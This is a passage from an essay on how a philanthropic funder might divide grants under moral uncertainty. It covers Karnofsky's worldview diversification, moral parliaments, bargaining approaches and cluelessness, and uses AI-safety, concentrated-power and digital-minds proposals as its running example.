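Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker that became Coefficient Giving in 2025, is the best-known funder to avoid a single measure. Karnofsky (2016), who was running it at the time, explained its approach in *Worldview Diversification*. He used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. These beliefs can be about facts, morality, or how to reason under uncertainty. The funder puts substantial money behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, then chooses grants within each by that worldview's own standards.

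Karnofsky argued that spreading money across worldviews could do the most good even if one worldview looked better than the rest. His rough guess was that, in many causes, spending ten times as much would achieve only twice as much. For example, a standard budget might do 5 units of good if spent on the best of ten worldviews and 1 unit if spent on any of the others. Spending ten such budgets on the best worldview would do 10 units of good, while spending one on each worldview would do 5 + 9 = 14. On these assumptions, spending everything on the best worldview does more good only if that worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

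Differences between worldviews are often much larger than that. Karnofsky compared malaria nets, which cost about $100 for each year of life saved, with campaigns to free hens from cages. On his estimates, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as the nets if a year of a chicken's life matters as much as a year of a human's, but no good if chickens don't matter. He thought it unlikely that the right value for a chicken would make the two roughly equal. So the case for spreading the money depends on doubting that such estimates are a good guide, or on rejecting the idea that the worldviews can be compared on one scale.

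He also argued from fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might all agree that whoever ends up with most of the money should spend some of it on the causes the others care about. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would lose only about half of what they could have achieved by their own standards, and everyone else would gain far more. Applying this argument to a funder who is unsure between worldviews assumes that the funder should treat them like people with a claim on its money, which many philosophers would dispute.

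In *Worldview Diversification*, Coefficient Giving currently lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive view. It divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that it "will fail to maximize impact by any single standard" and says it has no precise formula for balancing the four.

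Coefficient Giving still uses a common measure inside some of its budgets. For global health, its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) sets a minimum return. Each dollar must do at least as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or save a year of healthy life for every $100. Coefficient Giving increased its allocation to GiveWell's recommendations partly to make this standard match GiveWell's, because if the two differed, moving money from one to the other would do more good for the same total spending. One of its leaders also sees GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, while another thinks the minimum return already accounts for this.

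If our funder gives each view a third of the budget, each of the three proposals gets $10 million. Tripling the inclusive view's scores has no effect, because no view's points are compared with another's. The shares now determine how much each view counts relative to the others. If a fourth adviser who also favoured digital minds joined, and the funder kept the shares equal, digital-minds policy would get half of the money.

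Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, avoid this with a rule that divides a funder's money in proportion to their confidence in each moral theory. If you have 20% credence in a theory, you spend 20% of your money according to it. If that theory is split into two versions, they divide its 20% between them. But the rule doesn't cover all-or-nothing choices, such as whether a government should give a digital mind a right not to be deleted, because the government can't grant 30% of that right.

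A proportional split can also waste the whole budget. Kaczmarek and his colleagues describe a donor torn between a theory that favours creating more happy people and one that opposes creating any. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Our funder would have the same problem if one view favoured campaigning for legal rights for AI systems and another favoured campaigning against them. Kaczmarek and his colleagues therefore imagine representatives of each theory making deals about how to use their shares. In our funder's case, the representatives of the two views might agree to pay for research on whether AI systems can suffer.

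### A parliament of theories

Newberry and Ord develop the idea of a moral parliament, which Bostrom first suggested. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to the decision-maker's credence in it, and the delegates negotiate and vote to choose from a list of options.

Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. She has 30% credence in a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% in one that counts both, and 20% in a rule against eating pork. Kira would eat the pie if she followed the theory she has most credence in, and the linguine if she picked the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

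Under simple majority voting, a theory with 51% of the delegates could ignore all the others. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Real politicians would soon notice this, but the delegates are imaginary, so we can assume they never do.

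The parliament doesn't compare points across theories, and a theory gets no extra power for treating everything as at stake. But it may not settle our funder's choice. Suppose each of the three views has the same number of delegates, and they consider work against concentrated power as a compromise because no view puts it last. The survival delegates and the inclusive delegates each give that work a score of 4. If the delegates fail to agree, each proposal has a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so the survival delegates expect a score of 4.67 and the inclusive delegates expect 5. Both groups would therefore reject the compromise, everyone would vote for their own favourite, and the vote would end in a three-way tie.

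A better proposal could break the deadlock. If someone drafted a plan that scored 7 on the survival view and 6 on each of the others, every delegate would prefer it to the lottery. Weighted scoring with equal weights would also choose that plan, but only after someone had thought of it. Negotiation gives delegates a reason to look for such a plan.

Newberry and Ord also claim that parliaments can choose compromises that weighted scoring would miss. Say one option scores 10 on the first of two views and 1 on the second, another scores 1 and 10, and a compromise scores 5 on both. No set of weights puts the compromise first. But this advantage is limited, because with equal numbers of delegates for each view, the delegates would accept the compromise only if they disliked risk. Each side expects 5.5 from the lottery between the first two options, so delegates who care only about expected value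 would also reject the compromise.

Votes can also form a cycle. If the inclusive view gave concentrated power a 1 instead of a 4, two of the three views would prefer alignment to concentrated power, two would prefer concentrated power to digital minds, and two would prefer digital minds to alignment. Whoever set the order of the votes could then decide the winner. Newberry and Ord admit that this is a major defect. Considering many decisions together reduces the problem, because delegates can concede issues they care about less in return for support on issues they care about more. But a parliament that planned every future grant at once would be too complicated to use.

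*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, by Cotton-Barratt and Greaves, makes the bargaining exact by applying a standard solution from the mathematician John Nash. Nash's solution picks the option with the largest *product* of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. If no deal means that nobody gets any money, the products for our proposals are 40 for alignment, 128 for concentrated power and 0 for digital minds. Tripling one view's scale triples every product, so the order stays the same. But if no deal means the lottery, concentrated power leaves two views worse off and isn't an acceptable deal. Cotton-Barratt and Greaves leave open whether bargaining is better than a form of weighted scoring that first puts the theories on a common scale.

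Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets people try several of these procedures on the same set of charitable projects. Users enter their credences and choose a procedure, and the tool calculates how to divide the money. A funder could use it to find out whether a disagreement about grants comes from different credences or different procedures.

### What plural methods cost

Bargaining can end in deadlock, and it takes time even when it succeeds. Dividing the money in advance avoids much of this. Agreeing on the shares is slow, but afterwards staff who manage one budget don't have to convince those who manage the others. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant for an institute to encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety, which Coefficient Giving approved 12 days after the first conversation.

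A funder that uses several measures is also harder to hold to account for how it divides its money. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It says that powerful AI may arrive sooner than it had thought, and that organisations need to grow now to make good use of donations it expects later. These are reasonable grounds for spending more, but they don't show whether $1 billion is a better amount than $500 million. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote that his organisation hadn't worked out in much detail how to divide its money. It still has no formula, so an outsider can't check the result.

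Staff can also exploit having several measures by choosing a favorable one after a grant fails. Supporters of a failed alignment grant may say that it helped to build the field, and supporters of a failed policy grant may say that it was worth funding for the sake of moral diversity. A funder can limit this by writing down before each grant which view it is meant to serve and what would count as failure on that view. This lets people judge the grants, although it doesn't justify the share of funding each view receives.

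Balancing funding across causes can also lead to weak grants. Suppose there is only $3 million of good work on digital minds to fund. A funder with a fixed share of $10 million for that work would have to waste the other $7 million, save it, or lend it to another view's budget in return for a larger share later. In its early years, Open Philanthropy added money to a cause only until returns fell sharply or the money could clearly do more good elsewhere. That rule is better than a fixed quota, but it still requires some comparison between causes.

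Karnofsky thought worldview diversification made sense for large funders, but not for someone giving $100,000 a year. Our funder is somewhere in between. Karnofsky guessed that an area could absorb tens of millions of dollars a year before returns fell sharply, so our funder's $30 million might not exhaust the best opportunities in a single neglected field.

### Consequences nobody has listed

All these procedures assume that the advisers can say how well each proposal would do on at least one view. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves asks what happens if we can't predict the most important effects of our actions. We can safely ignore some unpredictable effects. A late train may change whom a researcher meets and which people are eventually born, but we have no reason to expect those changes to be good rather than bad. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness. Complex cluelessness is harder to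 dismiss, because we have good reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no reliable way to weigh those reasons against each other.

One example is the research grant that would cut existential risk by 6 in 100,000 but might also raise it by 1 in 1,000 by speeding up dangerous releases. If the chance of this harm could reasonably be anywhere from 2% to 15%, the grant's expected net effect ranges from lowering the risk by 4 in 100,000 to raising it by 9 in 100,000. Someone who refuses to pick a single probability between 2% and 15% can't say whether the grant is better than doing nothing.

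This is different from judging the two options equal. If they were equal, any small improvement to the grant would make it the better choice. But if the research became slightly more useful and reduced risk by 7 in 100,000, the net effect would still range from a benefit of 5 to a harm of 8, and the funder still couldn't say which option was better. Philosophers call such an ordering incomplete, because for some pairs of options neither is better and they aren't equally good.

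An incomplete ordering can still settle some choices. Suppose another team would do the same research, with the same chance of speeding up releases, but would reduce risk by 8 in 100,000. Its range overlaps with the original team's, but it does better by 2 in 100,000 whatever that chance is. The funder should prefer the new team, even without knowing whether to fund either one.

Anthony DiGiovanni goes further in a series of essays that begins with *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025). He argues that we don't know how likely the consequences of our actions are, and also that we haven't thought of many of them and have only a vague idea of others. To say that one grant is better than another for the whole future, we need to judge how all these unknown and vague possibilities balance out. DiGiovanni thinks that any precise answer would be arbitrary, and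 that the range of reasonable answers is so wide that concern for everyone's long-term welfare usually gives us no reason to choose one option over another.

The new entries on 80,000 Hours' list of AI risks give this some support, because a list that changed so much in a decade is unlikely to be complete now. In the table, concentrated power's total is only 2 points higher than alignment's, so one unlisted effect worth 3 points in alignment's favour would put alignment ahead. More advisers would help only if they thought of that effect.

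In the late train example, unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. If someone extends this argument to unknown effects in general, DiGiovanni can answer that having no reason to expect more good than harm isn't a reason to expect them to balance exactly. Good forecasters beat chance even on questions where they can't fully explain their reasoning, which supports the reply that people have to act and a careful best guess is better than none. But that evidence comes from questions whose answers someone eventually checks, unlike the total effect of a grant on the next million years.

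A stronger reply draws on Cotton-Barratt's point that we can predict the very distant future if civilisation enters a state it won't leave, such as extinction. The funder can use this to think about very distant effects, but it doesn't show that a particular grant makes extinction less likely, or that the future will be good if civilisation survives.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), which DiGiovanni wrote with Sylvester Kollin and others, offers a different response. Roughly, we set aside the effects we are clueless about and decide on the basis of the rest. If the funder has good reason to think a grant would protect people alive today, that may be enough to justify it, even if the funder has no idea how it would affect people in a million years. This approach could favour protection against AI-enabled pandemics over policy on digital minds that don't exist yet. It also means giving up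 on choosing by long-term value, and the answer may depend on how we group the effects before setting some aside.

If DiGiovanni is right, using several measures doesn't restore a complete ranking, because every measure omits the same unknown consequences. It can still help the funder compare proposals on the consequences we know about. A proposal that scored 3 on the survival view and 1 on each of the others would be worse than alignment research on all three, and the funder could reject it without weighting the views. None of the original three proposals is worse than another on every view, so to choose between them the funder needs an exchange rate between the views, a rule for sharing the money, or a reason unrelated to the far future, such as a promise to one of the teams.
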